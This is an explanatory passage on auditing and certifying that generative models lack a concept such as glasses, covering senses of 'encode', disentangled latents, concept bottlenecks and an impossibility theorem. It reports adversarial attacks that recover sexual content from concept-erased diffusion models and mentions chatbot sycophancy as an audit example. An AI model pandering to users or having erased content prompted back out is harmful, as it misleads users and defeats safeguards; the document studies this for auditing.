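# Certifying that a generative model does not encode a sensitive concept

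## What it means to say that a model lacks a concept

A generative model produces new images, text or other data resembling the examples in its training set. Its outputs can be illegal, invade someone's privacy or copy someone's work, so a regulator, court or customer may ask for evidence that a model lacks a particular concept. A concept here is a property that a person can name and can judge present or absent in an output, such as "wearing glasses" or "looks like this actor". The strongest evidence would be a certificate of absence, which is a statement that the model lacks the concept in a specified sense, together with its assumptions and either a proof or a bound on the error.

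The most serious use of certification is for illegal imagery, especially sexual images of children, where an auditor often cannot lawfully generate samples and look at them. UK lawmakers have taken up this problem. Well-known people want assurance that a generator cannot reproduce their likeness. Artists and studios want the same assurance for a style or a character, although copyright covers particular expression and not the ideas inside it, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains. A company that lets a model influence decisions about people may have to show that the model does not encode a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity.

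### How three kinds of generator work

Variational autoencoders, diffusion models and language models are all neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. A developer who releases a model for others to run releases its weights. The activations are the intermediate results that the network computes for each input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations step by step into an output.

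A variational autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns a photograph into a short list of latent variables, internal numbers that nobody observes directly, and the decoder rebuilds the photograph from them. For each latent variable the encoder gives a mean and a spread, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)),$$

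where $x$ is the photograph, $z$ the latent variables, $q(z|x)$ the encoder's spread of values for that photograph, and $p(z)$ a standard bell curve. The left-hand term rewards a faithful rebuild. The KL term measures how far the encoder's values stray from the bell curve, and it is the reason the network can generate at all: once training ends, one can set the encoder aside, draw latent variables from the bell curve and decode them into a face that belongs to nobody.

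To train a diffusion model, a program repeatedly adds a little random noise to an image until nothing recognisable remains, and the network learns to predict the noise. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write one step of this process as $q(z_t|z_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}(\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_{t-1}, (1-\alpha_t)I)$, which shrinks the previous version slightly and then adds a matching amount of noise. To make a picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise bit by bit. A text-to-image model also takes in an embedding, a list of numbers that a text encoder computes from the user's prompt, and this steers the picture towards the description. Many of these models work on a version of the image compressed by a variational autoencoder, so the two kinds of generator are often used together.

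A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software draws one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$ is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, $P(a|q) = \prod_i P(a_i|q, a_{<i})$, so a single very unlikely token makes the whole answer very unlikely.

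### Five senses of "encode"

Suppose a developer says that its generator of face photographs does not encode glasses. This is a much easier case than the ones people want certified, because glasses are harmless and easy to spot. Someone must still decide beforehand whether the concept includes sunglasses pushed up into the hair, a monocle, or the red marks that glasses leave on a nose.

The developer might mean that the model does not *produce* glasses when used in a particular way. The claim has to specify that use, because a model could generate ten thousand random faces without glasses and still produce them when a user types "librarian".

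The claim might instead be that glasses are not *decodable*, meaning that no predictor can detect them from the activations. Auditors usually test this with a probe, a small predictor trained on activations labelled "glasses" or "no glasses".

A concept is *localised* if a single unit or direction in the network carries it. A direction is a fixed set of weights on many activations, and the weighted sum of those activations is its score. If the concept is glasses, for example, then for most purposes the score should rise when glasses are present, and changing the score should add glasses to the face or remove them.

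A concept is *recoverable* if some input, or some manipulation of the activations, elicits it without changing the weights. Inputs include strange prompts and embeddings that no typed prompt would produce.

Finally, a concept is *relearnable* if a small amount of further training makes the model produce it. The definition must specify how many examples and training steps count as small.

| Sense | What "no glasses" then claims | Evidence the claim needs | Access |
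|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | Under the stated use, glasses appear no more often than a stated rate | Random samples from that use and a detector with a known error rate | Outputs |
| Decodable | No predictor of a stated kind reads glasses from the activations better than guessing | Labelled examples and probes, or a proof covering every predictor of that kind | Activations |
| Localised | No single unit or direction both tracks and controls glasses | A search over units and directions, then interventions on the candidates | Activations, with the ability to change them |
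| Recoverable | No permitted input or manipulation brings glasses out | Attacks with a stated budget, or a bound over a stated set of inputs | Outputs at least; weights for the strongest attacks |
| Relearnable | A stated amount of training does not bring glasses out | Training runs, with the same runs on a comparison model that never had the concept | Weights, or a service that trains the model on request |

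Most of these senses do not imply one another. But a model that generates pictures of glasses must also encode glasses in a form that a powerful enough predictor can decode, because the last activations determine the picture and a glasses detector can be run on the picture.

### Cases where the senses come apart

Language models provide the clearest case of information that can be decoded from a model but that the model does not produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three openly available models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a linear probe to predict from a model's activations whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it by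 hand. An auditor who read only the outputs would have recorded the fact as missing. Recognising a supplied answer is, however, less demanding than recalling it. The gap between how well the probe ranked answers and how well the models' own probabilities ranked them also varied from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, so how much an output test misses in one model is a poor guide to how much it misses in another.

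A model can also produce a concept freely without storing it in any one place. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons respond to several kinds of feature. An auditor could therefore check every neuron in the face generator, find none that responds only to glasses, and learn almost nothing about whether the model draws them.

The gap between what a model produces and what can be recovered from it depends heavily on how hard someone tries. Concept erasure, or unlearning, changes a model to remove a chosen concept. Mansi and colleagues applied a different erasure method to each of three versions of SD-Turbo, a fast text-to-image model, then attacked them to recover sexual content. With a budget of 100 attack queries, the average success rate was 0% for all three. With 10,000, it was 8%, 60% and 65%, and the rates had not levelled off. This is one of many failures among erased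 models, and an auditor who stopped at 100 queries would have missed it.

Relearning raises a different difficulty. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, trained a text-to-image model on some nine million photographs from which they had filtered out art, using a text encoder that had no visual training. They then fitted a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes that specialises a base model, to between 9 and 50 paintings by a single artist, and repeated this for 17 artists. In a user study, 76.2% of participants preferred the resulting style to that of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model with a great deal of art in its training data, when it had only the artist's name to go on. (Against a stronger way of using Stable Diffusion, the adapted model won only 31.5% of the time.)

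The filter missed some art: the researchers checked 10,000 of the remaining images by hand and found art in about 0.7%, mostly sculptures, logos and installations and no paintings. At that rate, the full set would contain roughly 65,000 such images. Still, the model had seen very little art, and it learned a painter's style from a few dozen examples. Quick relearning therefore cannot by itself show that a concept survived erasure, because a model that never had the concept might learn it just as fast. To find out, the auditor has to train such a model in the same way.

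None of the five senses is the same as absence from the training data, which is what developers can most easily document. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing the influence of training data from suppressing outputs, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, sorts methods in a similar way. Achieving one of these goals does not achieve the other. A developer could delete every in-copyright picture of Spiderman and retrain from scratch, and the new model might still draw something very like him by generalising from the remaining pictures, which could include people in Halloween costumes. A face generator with no glasses in its training set might still draw them if a prompt described two rings and a bridge. A filter that blocks pictures of glasses has to recognise glasses, so a product can still contain the concept even if its model does not.

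In November 2025, two courts issued seemingly contradictory rulings, within a week of each other, on what a model contains. In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the weights of Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce the training photographs. The Munich Regional Court held that the memorisation of song lyrics in OpenAI's models was itself an act of reproduction, as Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarised the ruling as finding that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models, even though the models hold them only as probability values. "Reproducibly contained" is close to "recoverable" in the table above.

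The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Getty had not argued that the model stored copies of its pictures, according to Faegre Drinker's *First major judgment on how UK copyright law applies to artificial intelligence* (2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* notes that Getty has since gone to the Court of Appeal. Both cases also concerned particular works. A style or a likeness has no original work to compare with the output, so it is harder to say what it would mean for a model to "contain" one.

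### One example against every input

One generated face with glasses is enough to show that a model can produce glasses, but showing that it never does is much harder, because that claim covers every prompt and every random starting point. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the more general point that queries can reveal failures, but no finite number of them guarantees anything without further assumptions.

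Evaluators usually also assume that the test inputs are a random draw from the inputs that matter. Under that assumption, clean samples limit how often the concept can appear. If glasses appear with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean images in a row is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this equal to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$. A thousand clean faces therefore support, at 95% confidence, a rate below about 0.3%. Within that limit, a service that makes a million faces a day could still put glasses on about 3,000 of them. The limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test inputs, so it does not cover a user who picks prompts in order to get glasses.

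### Tests, audits and certificates

A test is one procedure with a recorded result, such as the number of prompts used, images generated, and images that contain glasses. An audit is broader. Casper and colleagues describe it as a structured evaluation of how well models and methods meet specific criteria, and it may include many tests as well as documents and training records. An audit can end in a certificate, but most of the evidence auditors gather supports a weaker claim.

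Mansi and colleagues offer a certificate for erased text-to-image models, of the form

$$\Pr(p^* \le \hat{B} + \epsilon) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $p^*$ is the true probability that the concept appears when the model receives a random embedding from a defined neighbourhood of the concept's embedding. $\hat{B}$ is an estimate from samples, $\epsilon$ is a margin for sampling error and for mistakes by the classifiers that judge embeddings and images, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. For violent content in SDXL-Turbo without erasure, the estimate was 0.426 and the margin was 0.311, so with 99% confidence the true probability was at most 0.737.

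Most of that margin came from the classifiers, each of which was wrong about 13 or 14% of the time. Even if the image classifier had flagged no violent images, the bound would still have been 57.9%. The margin accounts for 31.1 points of this. The remaining 26.8 points come from embeddings in which the other classifier did not find the concept, which the method conservatively counts as possible leaks. Classifier accuracy limits how tight a certificate can be, and this would matter far more for an artist's style, which people themselves disagree about, than for glasses.

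The guarantee also depends on which region of embeddings it covers. Mansi and colleagues compared their upper bounds with ordinary attacks in 36 combinations of model, erasure method and type of concept, covering explicit or hateful imagery, artists' styles and celebrities' faces. In 4 of them, an attack succeeded more often than the bound. The attacking prompts were mostly gibberish, and the researchers suspect that the directions they chose did not cover these prompts. This doesn't refute the theorem, which applies only to random embeddings from one region. Even inside that region, the theorem limits only an average, so a model with a low certified bound could still have a small pocket of embeddings that reliably bring the concept back.

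The use of "certification" also varies between fields. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditing" when the verifier has the training data, and "certification" when the verifier lacks the data and checks a cryptographic proof from the developer. This distinction depends on access to the data, not on the strength of the claim, so an auditor with all the training data may still have only test results to offer.

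### What each kind of access allows

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this access, since the results come directly from the system being audited. With it, the auditor can estimate how often the face generator produces glasses and search for prompts that make it produce them.

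Access to activations, which Casper and colleagues class as one form of "grey-box" access, lets the auditor train probes and look for units or directions. Their example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its users' opinions. If no classifier could predict from the activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be better evidence against political pandering than any number of sample conversations. The same applies to glasses, but an auditor can try only some classifiers, and their failure is little evidence that the others would fail.

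Full access to the weights adds gradients, which show how each small change in an input affects the output, so an attacker can improve prompts methodically. It also lets the auditor edit the network and train it further. Developers fear leaks, so Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces through which an auditor can run any procedure on a model without being able to copy it. A service that trains the model on the auditor's examples may be enough for relearning tests alone. Access to training data and internal documents is separate, and Casper and colleagues call it "outside-the-box" access. An auditor can have every weight of the face generator and still not know how many of the people in its training photographs wore glasses.

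## Reading a concept's absence from disentangled latent variables

A face generator would be much easier to audit if each of its latent variables had one plain meaning. The auditor could go down the list (age, head angle, lighting, hairstyle) and look for glasses. Researchers call this a disentangled representation, in which each latent variable captures only one factor of variation, or underlying way in which the photographs differ.

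To check whether a model encodes a concept such as glasses, an auditor takes or trains a model with disentangled latents, changes one latent at a time while holding the rest fixed, and records what changes in the image. If no latent adds or removes glasses, the auditor has learned only that no single latent controls them. Concluding that the model does not produce glasses requires several more premises.

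### How a β-VAE separates factors

The usual model for this purpose is the β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with one extra number in its training objective. As Higgins, Matthey and colleagues set out in *β-VAE* (2017), training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

This is the ordinary variational autoencoder's objective, a reward for accurate reconstruction minus the KL term, with the KL term multiplied by $\beta$. Setting $\beta = 1$ recovers the ordinary objective. Higgins and colleagues derived the general version from the problem of reconstructing images as well as possible while keeping the KL term below some limit, where $\beta$ is the multiplier that enforces the limit.

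Penalizing the KL term limits how much the latents can encode. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) points out that the average KL term, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each), is an upper bound on how much information about each image can pass through the latents. If the encoder returned the same standard bell curve for every photograph, the KL term would be zero and the latents would carry no information about the photograph. With a high $\beta$, the latents therefore have room only for information that improves the rebuilt pictures by more than it adds to the penalty.

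Burgess and colleagues also suggest why this pressure tends to give each factor its own latent. Some factors affect the reconstructed picture more than others, so the encoder should record them more precisely. It can set the precision of each latent separately, so the most efficient arrangement is one factor per latent. When they trained models on pictures of a blob that moved vertically and horizontally, the ordinary autoencoder spread the blob's two coordinates over four latents, while a β-VAE with $\beta = 150$ used two.

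A researcher can inspect such a model by encoding a photograph, moving one latent from −3 to 3, and decoding a picture at each step. Higgins and colleagues did this with $\beta = 250$ on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and found separate latents for head angle, emotion and hairstyle. In the ordinary autoencoder, the latent that turned the head also changed the person's expression and sex, and whether they wore glasses.

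### Scores for disentanglement

Looking at sweeps is subjective, so researchers have proposed scores. One is the mutual information gap, from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018):

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j(k)};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j(k)} I(z_j;v_k)\Big).$$

Here $v_k$ is one of $K$ known factors, and $H(v_k)$ is its entropy, the uncertainty about its value. $I(z_j;v_k)$ is the information that latent $z_j$ carries about the factor, and $j(k)$ is the latent that carries the most. Suppose half the faces wear glasses, so that the entropy is one bit. If one latent carries 0.7 bits about glasses and the next most informative carries 0.1, the gap for glasses is 0.6. If two latents carry 0.4 bits each, the gap is zero. It is also zero if no latent carries any information about glasses, so the score cannot distinguish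 a concept that two latents share equally from one that is missing.

A high score can also mislead. *FAVAE* (2019) describes a case where a large $\beta$ on simple data makes one latent encode every factor. The other latents then carry little information, so the gap is wide even though the factors have not been separated.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, take a different approach, known as DCI for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They train predictors to recover each known factor from the latents, and record how important each latent is to each prediction. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of latent $i$'s importance that goes to factor $j$, the latent's disentanglement score is

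$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}.$$

A latent's disentanglement score is 1 if it helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. Completeness measures whether only one latent helps to predict each factor, and informativeness is the prediction error.

To get an overall score, Eastwood and Williams weight each latent by its share of the total importance. This sensibly ignores dead latents, but it also ignores a latent that encodes only glasses if glasses are not on the list of known factors. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still have a latent for the concept it is supposed to lack.

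The score also depends on the predictor. On pictures of a teapot, the same β-VAE scored 0.66 with a linear predictor and 0.90 with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.67 and 0.86, so the β-VAE's extra pressure made little difference. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), an early β-VAE paper, found image quality a poor guide to disentanglement, so it can't replace a score.

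*On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Abbati and colleagues, 2019) is the main historical test of these scores for protected attributes. The researchers trained over 90,000 predictors on over 10,000 representations of simple images, such as rendered shapes, toys and cars. Each predictor learned to predict one factor, and they checked whether its predictions shifted with a second factor, which they treated as sensitive. The two factors were independent, so ideally the predictions would not have shifted, but on five of the seven datasets the shift reached 15–25%.

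Representations with higher disentanglement scores usually leaked less, and DCI disentanglement correlated most strongly with lower leakage. Locatello and colleagues warn that a different collection of models might have shown a different relationship. Even if the correlation holds, a pattern across thousands of models is a reason to prefer disentangled ones but provides little evidence about whether a particular model leaks a particular attribute.

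### Consistency and restrictiveness

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives a pair of definitions that are more useful for certification. Suppose latent $z_1$ is meant to control glasses, and $z_r$ stands for all the other latents. Let $g$ be the generator, $s$ a perfect measurement of the glasses in a picture, and $r$ a perfect measurement of everything else.

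The latent is *consistent* if, once its value is fixed, no redrawing of the other latents changes the glasses:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s(g(z_1,z_r)) - s(g(z_1,z_r'))\|^2 = 0.$$

It is *restrictive* if redrawing it changes nothing except the glasses:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r(g(z_1,z_r)) - r(g(z_1',z_r))\|^2 = 0.$$

Neither property implies the other. A latent that controls glasses but also whitens the hair can be consistent without being restrictive. A latent that only adds glasses is restrictive, but it is not consistent if the age latent also adds reading glasses to old people.

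If an auditor varies the glasses latent and nothing else in the image changes, that is evidence of restrictiveness. A claim that the concept is absent depends on consistency. If the developer locks the glasses latent at "no glasses" and ships the model, the claim that it draws no glasses is true only if the other latents cannot bring them back.

Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on images of simple 3D shapes, each aimed at one property for one factor, and found a strong correlation between the two properties. The training method did not guarantee this, so they attribute it to tendencies built into the models. They also found models from an earlier study that scored high on one property and low on the other. They think the correlation has led many researchers to believe that labels for a factor are enough to disentangle it.

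Labels guarantee consistency, and so do matched pairs, such as photographs of different people wearing the same glasses. Shu and colleagues prove that if a generator reproduces the distribution of such pairs exactly, its glasses latent is consistent. This is the strongest result in this area for certifying absence, because a developer could train a generator this way, lock the latent, and have a theorem guaranteeing that ordinary sampling never produces glasses.

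The assumptions are demanding, though. No real generator matches its data exactly, so the developer would have to estimate consistency from samples, using a glasses detector in place of the perfect measurement. The proof also assumes that every factor can be recovered exactly from the image. The theorem covers only latents drawn in the normal way with the lock in place, so it does not protect against someone who has the weights and can undo the lock.

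### What a sweep takes for granted

Most models come without such a theorem, so the auditor has to rely on the sweep, which assumes that every factor has its own latent. When Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE on CelebA, varying one latent changed an elderly man into a younger woman, so that latent mixed age and sex. Their theory divides factors into independent and dependent ones and allows the dependent ones to stay mixed in leftover latents, and few sensitive attributes of real people are independent of everything else about them.

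Some factors cannot fit on one latent. For example, an angle that goes all the way round a circle has no natural beginning or end, so a model may need several latents to represent it. In the teapot experiments, the best-scoring model used three latents for the direction the teapot faced.

Glasses might also appear only when two latents are both high. Sweeping either one alone, starting from a face where both are near zero, would then not produce glasses. Sweeping ten latents one at a time, at seven settings each, takes 70 pictures per starting face, but trying every combination would take about 282 million.

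The auditor must also correctly identify what each latent changes. Someone varying the ordinary autoencoder's head-angle latent could easily write "head turns" and miss that glasses appear and disappear too. An artist's style or a private person's face would be much harder to spot than glasses. An impossibility theorem also shows that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee that latents match the factors people have names for.

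Sweeping a latent from −3 to 3 can also miss a rare concept. That range covers 99.7% of a standard bell curve, but a concept that appears in 0.1% of images could occupy only the part of one latent above 3.09, where 0.1% of the curve's area lies. In a model with 32 latents, about 8% of random draws have at least one value outside the range, so the sweep leaves out many images that the model produces.

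A latent records variation, so a concept that never varies in the training data needs no latent. If every photograph in the training set showed someone in glasses, the decoder would draw glasses on every face and no latent would control them. Glasses on every face would be obvious, but a painter's style would be easier to overlook in a generator trained only on that painter's work. Every picture would have the style, and no latent would switch it on or off. An auditor therefore has to look at the pictures themselves as well as at how they change when the latents vary.

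### Rare concepts and surrogate models

Suppose that glasses appear in 0.1% of the training images and that nothing else in an image indicates whether it will have them. To record their presence with certainty, the latents must carry at least the entropy of that yes-or-no fact:

$$-0.001\ln 0.001 - 0.999\ln 0.999 \approx 0.0079 \text{ nats per image.}$$

With $\beta = 4$, the value that *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* used for simple 2D shapes, recording glasses adds a penalty of at least $4 \times 0.0079 \approx 0.032$ nats per image on average. Almost all of the benefit comes from the one image in a thousand that has glasses. To offset this penalty, recording them must improve the reconstruction term by about $0.032/0.001 = 32$ nats on each of those images.

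How hard this threshold is to meet depends on how much of the picture the concept changes. If the decoder scores pictures by squared error with a variance of one, 32 nats corresponds to a fall of 64 in total squared error. Glasses that cover 300 pixels and change each of the three colour values by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, account for 81, so they would be worth recording. An earring that covers 10 pixels with the same colour change accounts for less than 3, so training would tend to drop it. At $\beta = 250$ the threshold is nearly 2,000 nats, and training would tend to drop the glasses too.

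The threshold rises only logarithmically as a concept becomes rarer. For a rare concept with frequency $p$, it is roughly $\beta(1 + \ln(1/p))$, so a concept in one image in a million needs only 59 nats at $\beta = 4$. Small or faint concepts are most at risk.

This problem is serious because the generators that people most want certified are large diffusion and language models, which, unlike β-VAEs, do not have a short list of disentangled latents. An auditor could train a β-VAE on such a model's outputs and inspect that instead, but this surrogate might have no latent for a concept that the audited model generates well.

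Burgess and colleagues show how this could happen. They gave a simplified model the true position, size, shape and rotation of white shapes in images, had it rebuild the images, and gradually raised the amount of information it could pass on. At 3.1 nats, only position was correct in the rebuilt images. Size was also correct by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. An auditor who examined the model at 7.3 nats would have found no sign that the original images contained different shapes.

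Lowering $\beta$ lets the model encode small concepts again, but it also weakens the pressure that keeps the latents separate enough for the auditor to interpret.

### Generators with named concept units

Instead of hoping that training will produce a latent for glasses, a developer can build one in. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, insert a layer in which every concept on a list has its own unit. For concept $i$ the layer computes a probability $\hat{c}_i$ that the concept is present, along with two lists of numbers, $w_i^+$ for "present" and $w_i^-$ for "absent". It passes on the mixture

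$$w_i = \hat{c}_i w_i^+ + (1-\hat{c}_i)w_i^-.$$

Training uses labelled images to make the probabilities accurate. To add glasses, a user sets the probability for glasses to 1.

To test this, the researchers took generated images in which a classifier did not find a concept, switched the concept on, and ran the classifier again. Across eight common attributes in CelebA, the classifier then found the concept in 25.6% of images from a generative adversarial network (a generator trained to fool a second network), 13.8% from a diffusion model and 16.3% from a variational autoencoder. The older methods they tried had success rates below 10%, but the new rates are still far too low for an audit. If switching glasses on fails three times out of four, the unit only weakly controls glasses, and there is no reason to expect that switching it off will reliably remove them.

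No list of concepts covers everything in a face, so the layer also has an unnamed part. When the researchers removed it, image quality fell sharply, with a standard measure of error rising to 44.1, compared with 8.2 to 9.3 for their complete models. The unnamed part therefore encodes much of what makes a face look real, and nothing prevents it from also encoding a concept missing from the list.

Concepts on the list can also pass through the unnamed part, because the only barrier is a training penalty on the cosine similarity between that part and each concept's numbers. The penalty pushes the two towards being perpendicular, but perpendicular vectors can still carry the same information. Suppose the glasses unit outputs $(1,0)$ for glasses and $(-1,0)$ for none, while the unnamed part outputs $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ in the same two cases. The cosine similarity is always zero, but either part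 alone is enough to tell whether there are glasses. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that concepts can leak in this kind of model.

They also propose using the named units to check whether a model has learned a concept. In one experiment with coloured digits, they scrambled the labels for "red" but not those for "green". The red unit then failed to pick out red digits, and they conclude that the model could not capture red. But they had changed only the labels, so the training images still included red digits, and a model that learned to imitate those images could draw red digits even if its red unit failed to pick them out. Such a failure is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the concept, though it is good evidence that the labels were bad.

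In 2025, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, added named units to existing generators. They insert a small autoencoder that translates the generator's activations into concepts and back again, and train only that, using labels from a separate classifier. They also built a simpler version that reads the concepts without sitting in the path that produces the image. The units agreed with a classifier about 72–90% of the time, and steering worked in about 11–68% of cases, depending on the method and dataset. (They could not reproduce the results of Ismail and colleagues, so their comparison relies on the published figures.)

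The success of steering also varied greatly between concepts. In one face generator, human raters saw a smile in 77% of the images generated with "smiling" switched on, but a woman in only 18% of those generated with "female" switched on. Accuracy would be even less informative for a rare concept. If glasses appeared in one image in a thousand, a unit that always output "no glasses" would be 99.9% accurate.

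This newer design keeps an unnamed part of 40 numbers. The teapot models of Eastwood and Williams used 10 latents for an entire picture, so 40 is ample space for one yes-or-no concept. Training only indirectly discourages the unnamed part from carrying the listed concepts. The original generator also stays frozen, so anyone with the weights can remove the inserted layers and recover everything it could do before.

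A named unit is still useful to an auditor, who can change its value and test the effect. It is evidence of absence only if the developer also shows that the unnamed part carries no information about the concept, and neither design does this.

### Certificates that borrow a generator's latents

Some methods produce formal certificates from a generator's latent variables, but they certify a model other than the generator. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes AuditAI, which can check a classifier that detects glasses. The classifier shares its latents with a face generator, and the researchers identified which latents control pose and expression. They let these vary within a range and calculate upper and lower limits for every layer of the classifier, including its final answer. If the limits leave only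 one possible answer, the classifier provably gives that answer throughout the range. For changes in pose, 1% of faces lacked such a proof when the range was small, and 48% lacked one when it was four times as wide.

*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss et al., 2021) introduces LASSI, a method for certifying that a classifier treats similar people alike. LASSI averages the latents of photographs with an attribute, such as pale skin, and subtracts the average for photographs without it to get a direction $a$. Starting from a person's latents $z$, it counts every point $z + t\,a$ with $|t| \le \epsilon$ as a similar person, and proves with high probability that the classifier gives all of them the same answer. For a classifier that detects smiles, the share of people with a certificate for skin tone rose from 0.6% with ordinary training to 98.0% with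 LASSI.

Both methods assume that the generator's latents represent the attribute properly, which is what an auditor of the generator needs to find out. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say their method is only as interpretable as the generator inside it. Peychev and colleagues say the validity of their certificates "depends heavily on the generative model", which may be unable to produce every relevant case. If a generator could not draw headscarves, for example, a classifier might easily pass a test of whether it ignores them, because the test would contain none.

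Peychev and colleagues checked their certificates on computer-drawn shapes, using images of each object at 15 angles. The classifier gave inconsistent answers for 0.3% of the test objects, and LASSI had certified none of them. This supports the method for rotation, but the check required actual images at every angle, and an auditor of illegal imagery could not lawfully collect the equivalent examples.

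## Why unlabelled data alone does not pick out the named concept

Suppose an auditor trains a β-VAE on a face generator's pictures and finds that no single latent controls glasses. The generator may never produce glasses, or the β-VAE may encode them fully but spread them across all its latents. No number of unlabelled pictures can rule out the second possibility.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data cannot determine which latents a model should have. Their theorem applies to any list $z$ of two or more independent latents with a probability density. For every such list there are infinitely many reversible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, but

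$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. A change in any one of the original latents therefore changes every one of the new latents.

The proof builds $f$ in four steps:

1. Replace each latent by its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the matching value on a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate or reflect the whole list, using a matrix with no zero entries. Independent standard bell curves form a cloud that looks the same from every direction, so the distribution stays the same, but every coordinate is now a mixture of all the old ones.
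4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which brings back the original distribution.

We can build a second generator from any generator by using $f(z)$ as its latents and having its decoder undo $f$ before applying the original decoder. Both generators produce the same images with the same probabilities. A method that uses only images must therefore give the same answer for both, even though latents that are disentangled in one are entangled in the other.

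Locatello and colleagues say their theorem may not surprise readers who know the older literature. Hyvärinen and Pajunen reached a similar conclusion in 1999 about nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent signals after an unknown process has mixed them. The newer theorem also gives an explicit way to make the latents completely entangled.

### Glasses at 45 degrees

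Take a face generator with two independent latents, each following a standard bell curve. The face has glasses whenever $z_1$ is positive, and $z_2$ controls age. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees gives

$$w_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The new latents are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A decoder that first rotates them back draws exactly the same faces, half of them with glasses. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses such a rotation to show why an ordinary variational autoencoder is not identifiable, meaning that the data do not determine its latents even up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling.

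In the rotated model, a face has glasses exactly when $w_1 > w_2$. The best guess from $w_1$ alone is "glasses" when $w_1$ is positive. In the plane with axes $z_1$ and $z_2$, this guess is wrong in two wedges of 45 degrees each. Faces are equally dense in every direction from the origin, so the wedges contain a quarter of them, and the guess is right 75% of the time. The best guess from $w_2$ alone, which is "glasses" when $w_2$ is negative, is also right 75% of the time.

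Before the rotation, $z_1$ carried the full one bit of information about glasses and $z_2$ carried none. After the rotation, each latent carries about 0.28 bits by itself, although the two together still carry one bit. The mutual information gap for glasses falls from 1 to 0. A developer who assumed $w_1$ was the glasses latent and fixed it at −1 would still find glasses on 16% of faces.

The problem gets worse with more latents. A rotation can spread $z_1$ evenly over ten latents, each of which then predicts glasses correctly only 60% of the time. Suppose glasses are also rarer, appearing only when $z_1$ exceeds 2, which happens for 2.3% of faces. If an auditor starts from the average face and moves one latent at a time from −3 to 3, $z_1$ never rises above $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$, so none of the ten sweeps shows glasses.

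So a model can contain complete information about a concept even though no single latent reveals it. This undermines only audits that examine latents one at a time. Both versions of the generator generate faces with glasses equally often, so random samples are as informative as before. A linear probe trained on labelled faces would also soon find $w_1 - w_2$.

### What happened in 14,000 trained models

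The theorem concerns what data can establish in principle. In practice, the training method might tend to produce the latents that people would choose, and Burgess and colleagues suggested a reason why a β-VAE should do so. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) accept that this could happen, since the theorem does not account for the structure of real images.

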